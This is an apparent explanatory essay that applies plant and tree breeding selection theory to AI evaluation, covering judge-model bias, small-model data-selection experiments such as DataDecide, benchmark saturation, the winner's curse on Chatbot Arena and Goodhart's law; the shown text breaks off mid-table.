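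Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2025), in *Don’t Benchmark Phenomic Prediction Against Genomic Prediction Accuracy*, argue against any such comparison. Their first reason is that the cross-validation statistic does not reliably indicate the accuracy in the breeder's equation. A genomic model's score reflects how well it predicts breeding values, while a phenomic model's score reflects how well it predicts the candidates' measured values, including the effects of soil. They show this algebraically and by reanalyzing data from three studies. According to Science Societies' *Do not directly compare cross-validation results between genomic and phenomic predictions* (2025), some phenomic models in those data looked better than the genomic ones but were less accurate.

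Their other reason would hold even if both accuracies were correct. The breeder's equation also includes selection intensity and cycle length, which the two technologies affect differently. A breeder can read DNA from a seed before planting it, whereas most phenomic methods need a grown plant, so selection on markers may produce more gain per year even if it is less accurate. Selection on images may still produce more gain if images are cheap enough to cover many more candidates.

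Field measurements support the concern about shared error. *MegaLMM*, which presents a statistical method for data with thousands of traits, includes an analysis of 1,092 wheat lines whose drone images and yields came from the same plots. In early February, reflectance at most wavelengths had a genetic correlation of about 0.2 with yield but a measured correlation near zero. In early March, reflectance at some wavelengths had a measured correlation of about −0.2 and a genetic correlation near zero. A breeder using measured correlations would have discarded useful readings in February and kept useless ones in March.

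Separating the two kinds of correlation also seemed to improve prediction. Among models that used the images, estimated accuracy was 0.58 without the separation and 0.73 with it. A standard model that used only markers reached 0.43. Results were similar in 19 other trials. These accuracies were calculated with the genetic-correlation estimate, which was the least reliable remedy in Runcie and Cheng's simulations, so the ranking of the models is more credible than the exact figures.

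A predictor can also mislead by measuring a different trait. Dallinger, Löschenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Predictor bias in genomic and phenomic selection*, tried to predict the yield of 461 Austrian wheat lines from the near-infrared light their grain reflects. These spectra predicted yield about as well as DNA markers at two sites and better at the third. But breeders normally use them to estimate protein, which tends to be low in high-yielding wheat. Protein's correlation with measured yield was −0.25 to −0.41, but its correlation with predicted yield was 0.51 to 0.77 in size, so the model was largely predicting low protein. When Dallinger and colleagues removed the part of yield that protein could account for, the spectra's predictive ability ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, and that of markers from 0.15 to 0.29.

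Some of the trade-off between yield and protein is genetic, so selecting on the spectra could still raise yield. It would also lower protein, which few wheat breeders want, and a check against yield alone would not reveal the loss.

Breeders can reduce shared error by adjusting their measurements for soil differences across the field. Science Societies' *Genomic information as proxy to deal with the missing comparability* (2026) describes a soybean study that tested such adjustments on real and simulated data. The adjustments made models worse at predicting the plants' measured values but better at predicting the true genetic signal. A breeder who judged the adjustment by cross-validation against raw measurements would have rejected it.

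*Optimizing biomass partitioning in wheat using UAV-based hyperspectral phenomic and genomic prediction* (2026) made similar adjustments. In a separate trial of advanced wheat lines, the correlation with yield was still 0.61 for drone images and −0.01 for markers. The article acknowledges that some non-genetic effects may remain. It recommends markers for choosing parents and images for screening lines already in the field. That division makes sense even if some of the 0.61 is shared error, because markers with a correlation near zero could not help a breeder select for yield in that trial.

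### Goodhart's law and cross-validation

In a 2025 talk, *Goodhardt's law and plant breeding*, Daniel Runcie applied Goodhart's law to breeders' research methods. For two decades, researchers have judged genomic prediction models almost entirely by cross-validation. Runcie was concerned that they had consequently found many ways to raise the accuracy score without increasing genetic gain. He presented preliminary results from a literature survey and simulations, and asked whether other areas of agricultural statistics had the same problem. The abstract gives no estimate of how many published improvements fail to increase genetic gain.

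*The use of cross-validation has overestimated the value of genomic selection* (2026) argues that cross-validation is appropriate only when breeders use genomic prediction to increase selection intensity, by predicting extra, unmeasured candidates. A breeder who already has yields for all the candidates needs to know how much information the markers add to those yields, and accuracy on unmeasured lines does not show this. If the aim is a faster breeding cycle, the model has to predict the descendants of new crosses, which may differ from any line in the test. The preprint recommends formulas and simulations instead. A commenter thought it had left out one of the most promising uses, in which a company tests each line at only some sites and predicts its performance at the others.

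Family structure can also inflate the score, as Werner, Gaynor and colleagues (2020) warn in *How Population Structure Impacts Genomic Selection Accuracy in Cross-Validation*. If some families yield more than others, a model can score well by identifying each line's family, which is little help to a breeder choosing among lines from the same family.

### Two AI evaluations with the same judge

None of these studies tested AI models, so applying their results to benchmarks is an inference. But the condition that matters is easy to meet. It is that something irrelevant to users affects both a proxy score and the more realistic target evaluation a developer uses to validate it.

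The shared automatic grader in the earlier example, which favored long answers, is one such influence. Developers often use a language model as the grader, called a judge model. Suppose one judge model grades both evaluations. Among a set of checkpoints, usefulness to users accounts for a quarter of the variance in each score, the judge's biases for half, and noise for the remaining quarter, and the three are unrelated. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.75. Repeated runs also give each score a reliability of 0.75, because the judge's biases stay the same from run to run, just as usefulness does. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation to 1, so the developer concludes that the proxy is perfect apart from noise. But the proxy's correlation with usefulness, after removing noise, is 0.58.

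If the standard deviation of usefulness is 5 points, the developer would expect to gain 7.1 points by picking the best of twelve checkpoints, but the real expected gain is 4.1.

Answer format can have the same effect. If both evaluations accept only a single letter or a number in a fixed place, a checkpoint that ignores that format will do badly on both, however well it reasons. Leaked questions can also have this effect, because a checkpoint that saw public questions in training will do well on both evaluations if they both draw on those questions.

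Shared error can also hide a good proxy. When the benchmark's grader rewards long answers and the target evaluation's grader penalizes them, the two scores might barely agree even if both partly reflect usefulness, as with the opposite correlations in the wheat simulations.

The clone remedy suits AI well because a developer can test the same weights repeatedly. A related checkpoint from another run would be a poor substitute, as the nearest relatives were in the wheat simulations. But an independent check also has to change the conditions that the proxy and the target share. People, or a judge with different preferences, should grade the target evaluation. Its tasks should be written after the training data were collected, in the form users would give them. Some tasks need no judge, for instance when the developer can check whether a program does what the user needed.

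A second judge model is less independent if its makers trained it on similar data or on the first judge's answers, so it is worth having people grade at least a sample.

Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters. In the example above, suppose a new judge with unrelated tastes regrades the saved answers from the target evaluation, and usefulness again accounts for a quarter of the variation. The correlation with the proxy then falls from 0.75 to 0.25. This is lower than the proxy's true correlation with usefulness because the new judge also has irrelevant tastes. Several proxies can still be compared fairly this way, provided that none of them shares those tastes, because the new judge's errors then reduce every correlation by the same factor. With only twelve checkpoints, though, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.28, so a small difference between proxies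 would be weak evidence that one is better.

Whether a shared influence is an error depends on the target. If the finished product must return answers in a fixed format, skill at that format is part of what users need, so the check should not remove its influence.

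## Experiments that use small models to choose how to train large ones

Developers could find the best training text for a large language model by training a full-size model on each candidate collection, but a single run can cost millions of dollars. They therefore train small models on the collections, compare their scores and use the winning collection for the large model. In breeding terms, the small models' score is the secondary trait and the large model's score is the target trait.

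### Selecting trees before they are grown

Tree breeders select early because waiting is expensive. Japanese larch for pulpwood takes 25 to 28 years to reach harvest in the Chinese province of Henan. Lai, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Age-related trends in genetic parameters for Larix kaempferi*, followed 78 clones to age 15 and calculated how much a breeder would gain by choosing sooner. They multiplied the relative efficiency at equal intensity by the ratio of the times the two methods take:

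efficiency per year = *r*G × √(*R*early / *R*late) × *T*late / *T*early

Here *R* is the repeatability of a clone's average, which corresponds to broad-sense heritability. Height at age 2 had a genetic correlation of 0.90 with height at age 15, and repeatability was 0.77 at age 2 and 0.64 at age 15. The relative efficiency is therefore 0.99 before counting time. If the rest of the breeding cycle adds six years, selecting at age 2 takes 8 years per cycle instead of 21 and gains 2.6 times as much per year. The correlation may be somewhat too high, because Lai and colleagues fitted smooth growth curves to the measurements.

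A breeder can also select too early. Yin, Li and Lu (2025), in *Early–Late Correlations of Growth Traits of Eucalyptus urophylla S.T. Blake Clones*, measured 12 clones for seven and a half years. For trees cut at age 6, selecting on trunk volume at age 1 was useless, with an efficiency per year of −0.09. Efficiency reached 1.07 at age 2 and peaked at 1.32 at age 3.5. After that, the correlation with final volume kept rising, but the time saved shrank faster. The exact optimum is doubtful because the fitted curve gives an impossible correlation of 1.22 at age 6.

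A weak early correlation can also come from noisy measurement. *Genetic parameter changes and age−age correlations in Pinus koraiensis growth* reports that, in a 40-year trial of Korean pine, the measured correlation between early volume and volume at age 40 started at about 0.3, while the genetic correlation started above 0.6. More replicates would help in that case, but not for the eucalyptus breeder at age 1 if the genetic correlation there is really near zero.

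In the AI experiments, model size takes the place of age. A very small model may not predict much about the large one, while training a nearly full-size model saves little compute. But a seedling grows into the tree, whereas a developer trains the large model from scratch. Testing training choices at two model sizes is therefore more like growing the same varieties in pots and then in a field, where genotype-by-environment interaction can change their ranking.

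### Twenty-five collections of text at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the larger models on every candidate, which developers normally can't afford to do. The candidates were 25 corpora, or text collections. Some were well-known collections of web pages, and others were variants that left out a source such as computer code, removed duplicates more strictly, or kept only the pages that a quality filter rated highly. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), with three random seeds each. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

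Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and common sense. The target was the average score of the three 1-billion-parameter models trained on each corpus. Decision accuracy was the share of the 300 pairs of corpora for which the small models' scores gave the same order as the large models' scores, so guessing would give 50%.

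Models with 150 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of about 80%, and training one takes about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same amount. For the same compute, fully training a small model and partly training a larger one gave similar accuracy.

To compare this with the breeding formula, decision accuracy has to become a correlation. If both scores follow a bell curve, the conversion is:

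decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

An accuracy of 80% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, and one of 60% to only 0.31. Choosing the best of 25 corpora has a selection intensity of 1.97, so a developer who chooses by the 150-million-parameter models should gain 1.6 standard deviations of the target score. Testing all 25 and then training one large model on the winner takes about as much compute as one and a half large runs. A developer who trained large models on two randomly chosen corpora and kept the better model would gain 0.56 standard deviations, mainly because this method compares fewer corpora.

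Individual benchmarks differed widely from the average. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave good decisions with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gave almost no good decisions until the models reached the target size.

### Why extrapolation did not beat a simple ranking

Ranking at one size has an obvious weakness. One corpus may produce better small models while another overtakes it as the models grow. A scaling law, which is a curve relating performance to compute, could in principle predict such crossovers. Magnusson and colleagues fitted one to each corpus in two steps:

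*L* = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

The first equation predicts the loss *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from the compute *C*. The second converts loss to benchmark accuracy. The other letters are fitted constants. The eight variants tested differed in the number of constants, whether they used early checkpoints, and whether they skipped the step through loss. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute.

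One reason is that fitting a curve takes more compute, because it needs models of at least three sizes. Another is probably noise. When fitted to every size below the target, the standard variant missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and the best by 2.6. Only errors that differ between corpora can alter the ranking, and extrapolation magnifies them. Magnusson and colleagues saw the curves cross frequently but could not easily separate real crossovers from noise. The success of the simple ranking suggests that few of the crossovers were real, at least up to 1 billion parameters. Over a longer jump in size, real crossovers could be more common, and a good scaling law more useful.

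### Training settings as an environment

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that companies tune the settings of a large run to its data. The corpus that performs best under fixed settings may not be the best once each corpus has the settings that suit it.

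The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, mattered most. Wang and colleagues compared a popular web corpus with a version that had fewer duplicates, using 125-million-parameter models. The original corpus won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from the approximate change in loss on test text after a single step:

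change in loss ≈ −*η* × (alignment) + (*η*²/2) × (curvature)

Here *η* is the learning rate. Alignment measures how far the training text pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the test text. The curvature term reflects how that benefit changes along the step. It grows with the square of *η*, so it can reverse the ranking at ordinary learning rates but has little effect at tiny ones.

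They therefore trained the small models with unusually low learning rates, ranked 23 data recipes, and compared the ranking with that of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. In plant breeding, a change in ranking between environments is a genotype-by-environment interaction, and the usual remedy is to find a nursery whose ranking matches the farm's. Small models trained at these low rates perform poorly, but only their ranking matters. The largest target models again had about 1 billion parameters, so the remedy has not been tested at the scale of commercial models.

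### Signal, noise and heritability

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell, using little compute, which benchmarks lead to good decisions. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score, among models that used similar amounts of compute. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score. Using the DataDecide models, they found that the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither measure alone was correlated with it.

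The signal-to-noise ratio resembles heritability, since both rise when candidates differ more or the measurements become steadier. The scores of 25 candidates on a bell curve span about 3.9 standard deviations on average, so if noise is equal for all of them, a rough estimate of reliability is 1 − (3.9/ratio)². A ratio of 10 then means a reliability of about 0.85, and a ratio of 5.5 means about 0.50. Noise alone would produce a ratio of about 3.9, so a benchmark with a ratio of 2 barely distinguishes the candidates, though a reader might take that ratio to mean that the signal is twice as large as the noise.

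The two measures also differ in ways that matter for selection. Signal depends only on the best and worst models, so it tends to grow as more models are compared. With 100 candidates, noise alone would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5. The noise measure covers only fluctuations within one training run, while a recipe's score also depends on the random seed. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 extra models and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. This result supports using checkpoint noise to compare benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large.

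Like heritability, the ratio does not include the genetic correlation, so a benchmark can separate small models reliably by a quality that does not matter in large ones. The table gives each benchmark's ratio among 1-billion-parameter models and its decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of the larger ones. It lists both for the usual score, such as the share of correct answers, and for bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

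| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
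| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |

SQuAD has the highest ratio for the usual score but the third-lowest decision accuracy. A breeder who saw this pattern would suspect that the measured trait is highly heritable but has a weak genetic correlation with the target trait.

Bits per byte raised the ratio for most benchmarks, and decision accuracy improved for 90% of them. But Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models, so changing the measure also changes the target. DataDecide offers a stricter check because it kept the large models' accuracy as the target. Judging small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy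 stayed near chance and passed 80% only when the large models were also judged by a probability. The GSM8K row therefore probably does not mean that small models can predict which large models will solve more problems.

Another intervention was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of all 57, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A smaller test can thus be better if the questions it drops add mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues suspected that low ratios were also a sign of faulty questions. They noted that of 20 subjects with many known errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

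Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints is like measuring a plant several times. It raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when applied to both small and large models. The gain is modest partly because averaging within one run can't remove the variation caused by the random seed.

### Eighty measurements from an expert's solution

A wrong answer shows little about how close a weak model came to the right one. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the weak model a solution written by a stronger model and record how well the weak model predicts each next token, or piece of text. They take ten measurements, such as whether the correct token was among the model's five best guesses, and average each in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, to produce 80 proxy metrics.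 The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

On the 25 DataDecide corpora, the best metric exceeded 85% decision accuracy using about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking small models by their benchmark scores needed more than a tenth of the target compute, roughly 10,000 times as much, to do as well. Part of the advantage may be luck, because the metric was the best of 80 tested on the same corpora.

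Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 finished models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They in effect built a selection index, learning weights for the 80 metrics from preferences between pairs of models. They used four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models to learn the weights, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. The index's average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Three metrics combined reached 0.78, so most of the 80 added little.

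This test used benchmarks that were new to the index but mostly familiar models, so it is weaker evidence of how well the index would rank models from an unfamiliar family. Loss on web text is also an easy baseline to beat. A developer who already has scores on four related benchmarks might predict the fifth quite well from their average.

A third experiment used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its accuracy on ten easier benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. This resembles early selection in trees more closely, since the early model becomes the late one. But the experiment followed only one model, so it doesn't show whether early checkpoints would rank several models correctly.

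### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark that every candidate fails is as useless for selection as a saturated one. The loss of information begins well before either extreme. Suppose all problems are equally hard and candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of *s*, measured in the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem. If the average candidate solves a share *p* of *n* problems, reliability is roughly:

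reliability = *n* × *s*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *n* × *s*² × *p*(1 − *p*))

The table uses 41 problems and *s* = 0.5. At this value of *s*, a candidate one standard deviation above average solves 62% of the problems on a test where the average candidate solves half.

| Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.48 |
| 97.6% | 0.19 |

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from one end of this range to the other in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%, and AI models had solved every problem at least once. Epoch AI scores models only on the private problems, which are 41 of the 43. The top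 two scores differ by three problems, and the next model can improve on the record by only one.

Errors in the answer key can artificially limit scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Saturation is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 widely used benchmarks and defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. The survey adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. A developer could use one as a minimum standard, or to choose among weaker models that still make mistakes on it.

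Replacing a saturated benchmark with a much harder one can leave the candidates scoring near zero again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 open problems that requires computer-checkable proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the standard budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none, so the test could not have helped anyone choose among those four. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. For small models that score near zero, measuring the probability of the correct answer is a cheaper way to tell them apart, as the programming benchmarks in DataDecide showed.

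### How closely these experiments test the breeders' formula

The experiments support the idea of indirect selection, since testing many recipes on small models identified good ones with a small fraction of the compute. They don't directly test the formula for a correlated response, which predicts how large the gain will be. Decision accuracy treats a wrong choice between two nearly identical corpora the same as choosing the worst corpus over the best. Forest researchers have used a similar measure. *Age trends of genetic parameters, early selection and family by site interactions* counts how many larches chosen early were among the best tenth at age 16.

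Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring gain. They trained larger models on the few recipes that did best with small models, then compared the best result with the best that any recipe could achieve. With standard learning rates and a short list of recipes, the loss could be more than 0.25 higher than the best achievable. A breeder would also want to know how much better the chosen recipe was than the average one.

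The candidates in the data experiments are recipes, which are less fixed than clones because repeated runs of the same recipe produce different models. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. The DataDecide recipes range from lightly cleaned web text to heavily filtered collections. A team choosing among small refinements of one good recipe has less variation between candidates, so it should expect lower reliability and probably decision accuracy below 80%.

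These experiments all use small models to predict a larger model's test score, often on the same benchmark. Errors shared by the small and large models' scores, for instance from quiz questions in the training text, can therefore raise decision accuracy even if the chosen corpus makes models no more useful. The experiments estimate how well small models' benchmark scores predict those of larger models, but a developer still needs a separate estimate of how well the large model's score predicts its value to users.

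Researchers could test the formula directly with the models that Magnusson and colleagues released. They could estimate reliability from the repeated seeds and estimate the correlation between sizes from half of the corpora, predict the gain from choosing the best of the other half, and compare that prediction with the large models' scores. Repeating this over many random splits would show whether the predicted gains are right on average, although the answer would be imprecise with only 25 corpora.

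## Picking the highest score among many model variants

A developer with many variants of a model usually keeps the one with the highest score, a practice called best-of-N selection. The winner will probably score lower if the developer tests it again, a drop known as the winner's curse.

The variant with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. A second test of the same kind has new noise, which averages zero, so only the part of the variant's lead that came from quality is expected to remain. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected lead on the second test is the first lead multiplied by the reliability.

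Suppose a developer tests 20 independent variants on a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8. The best score should be 1.87 standard deviations above the average. On a fresh test of the same kind, this lead shrinks to about 1.49, because a fifth of it was luck. If the benchmark has a true correlation of 0.5 with the target, the response formula gives a target gain of 1.87 × √0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.84 standard deviations of the target. The fresh test doesn't reveal this weak correlation, because qualities that are irrelevant to users raise the score again.

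Choosing the highest score is still the best policy if the developer has tested all the variants equally well, but it can be wrong otherwise. For example, a lead of 10 points on a quick test with a reliability of 0.5 implies an expected true lead of 5 points, while a lead of 8 points on a longer test with a reliability of 0.8 implies one of 6.4.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the breeder's equation on picking the highest-scoring variant. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, in batches of four, for tasks such as classifying questions. Hu and Tang picked the rewrite in each batch that scored best on one set of test items, then measured its lead over the batch average on other items. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the equation predicted the share of the lead that remained on the other items with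 an average error of 0.064. With 16 selection items, only 1 to 51% of the lead remained. The equation's inputs came from the same data, so this tests its form more than its ability to forecast.

The predicted share was too high where a few rewrites were disastrous. This is probably because disastrous rewrites increase the spread of true quality, which raises the estimated reliability, without making it easier to tell the good rewrites apart.

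### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the comparisons between them.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the leaderboard's comparisons from January to March 2025 and found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under code names. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The companies did not have to publish every score, so they could publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

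In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. The detailed text and the appendix both give this figure, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants.

We can also use the appendix to separate noise from real differences. With 3,000 votes per variant, the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The best of 20 variants should beat the average by 1.87 standard deviations, so a gain of 50 points implies a total standard deviation of about 27, nearly all of it from real differences between the variants. About 3 of the 50 points would be noise, and the other 47 would remain in a fresh set of votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, about 8 points would be noise. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as bias, but the part that would remain even after infinitely many votes is the advantage of having picked a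 better variant.

If the variants are identical, the whole gain is noise and should be about 12 points for 20 variants and 14 for 50. The appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 because it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce the part of the winner's score that is due to luck. In the example with 20 variants and 3,000 votes, these differences reduce that part from 12 points to 3.

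Singh and colleagues also submitted real models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so noise easily explains the gap. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, this gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Keeping the higher-scoring of two models, instead of submitting one at random, raises the expected score by half the gap.

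LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes arrived. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that they simulated identical submissions. It objects that the original simulation mixes noise with real differences, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

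The noise is small, as the operators say. But if the assumed spread is correct, a company that tests 20 variants on the leaderboard's own voters also gains the 47 real points, and a company with one submission does not. LMArena says any company could submit several variants if there was capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. A real advantage with these voters may also be less useful for a company's customers. If the score has a true correlation of 0.5 with what those customers need, the 47 points amount to about 0.9 standard deviations of that target, half the gain under a perfect correlation.

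The leaderboard's later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several variants. The score of a model that was tested privately before release stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The fresh votes remove the effect of lucky scores in private testing, but companies that test more variants still benefit from having more to choose from.

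### A fair score for the winner

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. Plant breeders routinely do this by putting the lines they select one year into new trials the next. Hu and Tang tested this remedy on models that had rewritten their instructions for 19 rounds, with the same 16 questions used to choose in every round. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring an improvement of only a few points would take several hundred new questions.

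Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate protocol called SIREN. It applies to prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model with each task. A search program first tries many prompts on practice questions and produces a shortlist, which the evaluator does not change after that. The evaluator then splits a separate pool of questions in two, scores the prompts on one half, and converts the scores into weights that favor the better prompts. The result for that split is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. The evaluator averages the results from ten random splits and estimates the margin of error by randomly reweighting the questions many times.

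The proof that this margin is valid assumes a fixed shortlist, a large pool of questions and weights that change smoothly with the scores. The margin accounts for repeating the evaluation with new questions, but not for repeating the search, which might produce a different shortlist. Choosing only the top prompt violates the smoothness assumption. In a simulation with close competitors, the intervals for that rule contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7 to 96.0% for smooth weights.

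Xu and colleagues tested eleven models on mathematics and law questions, using two search programs. When an evaluator chose a prompt and reported its score on the same pool of questions, that score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. In mathematics with random search, this method was right in only 21 of 44 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt, while SIREN was right in 42.

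SIREN succeeds here partly by definition, because the reference value is the performance of its own weighting rule. That rule gives a prompt only about 11% more weight than one that scores 10 percentage points lower, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who uses the top prompt should usually expect better performance than the reference value.

A fairer comparison for that developer is a baseline that repeatedly splits the pool in half, picks the top prompt on one half and scores it on the other. Its average was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the naive score in all four combinations of subject and search program. The winner's curse was therefore probably less than a point in these tests, and the rest of the reported bias came from comparing different rules. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also compare each method with its own target.

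### Variants that resemble each other

Variants of one model are rarely independent. They share most of their training and answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the top score's expected lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.9, the lead falls from 1.87 to 0.59 standard deviations. Two independent variants would give 0.56, so the effective number of candidates is about two.

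*The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studied this with prompts for three text-classification tasks and two small models. The winning prompt's score was more inflated when there were more prompts to choose from, and the inflation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, it reached 8.8 percentage points on one task.

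Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. Their effective number was about 2 to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number worked well.

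For a given amount of noise, correlation between prompts reduces the bias, although the preprint presents it as a reason why the bias exceeds the textbook value. The 8.8-point bias is also hard to reconcile with so few effective candidates. On 100 questions, the noise in a prompt's score has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so a bias that large would take at least 16 independent prompts. The effective number of candidates seems to depend heavily on how one estimates it.

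The real gain is also smaller when the variants are similar. A hundred more rewrites from a language model may add little variety, so a developer might do better to vary the training data or the starting model. With a fixed budget, testing more prompts also means asking fewer questions per prompt, much as breeders must choose between testing more candidates and growing each one in more plots. The preprint found that nearly the whole budget should go to questions when scores are already near their ceiling, but that trying more prompts keeps helping when there is room to improve.

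### Very strong selection

If all the scores follow a bell curve, stronger selection always raises the target. In the opening example, the target rises 0.45 standard deviations for each standard deviation by which the top variant's score exceeds the average. That margin grows slowly, from 1.87 standard deviations with 20 variants to 3.85 with 10,000, and the target rises less than half as much.

A rare but large error changes this. Suppose one variant in a thousand is only average for users but gets a near-perfect score because of a fault in the automatic grader. If such a variant is among the candidates, the developer will select it.

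| Independent variants | Target gain, normal errors | Target gain with the grading fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

With the fault, a developer who tests 1,000 variants does worse than one who tests 20. If the faulty variants were worse than average for users, the gain would eventually become negative as more variants were tested. A developer could detect almost none of this from the correlation between measured score and target across all variants, because faulty variants that score five standard deviations above average lower it only from about 0.45 to 0.44.

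### The theorems on Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out which kinds of error have such effects. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the target and *ξ* the error, and study what happens among the candidates with the highest *M* as that group shrinks. Five of their six theorems assume that the error is independent of the target. The table gives those five results, combining two that concern the same distributions. In a power law, the probability density falls as a power of the value, such as *x*^−4, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The theorems require exponents above 3, which keeps the variance finite.

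| Target | Error | Result of ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
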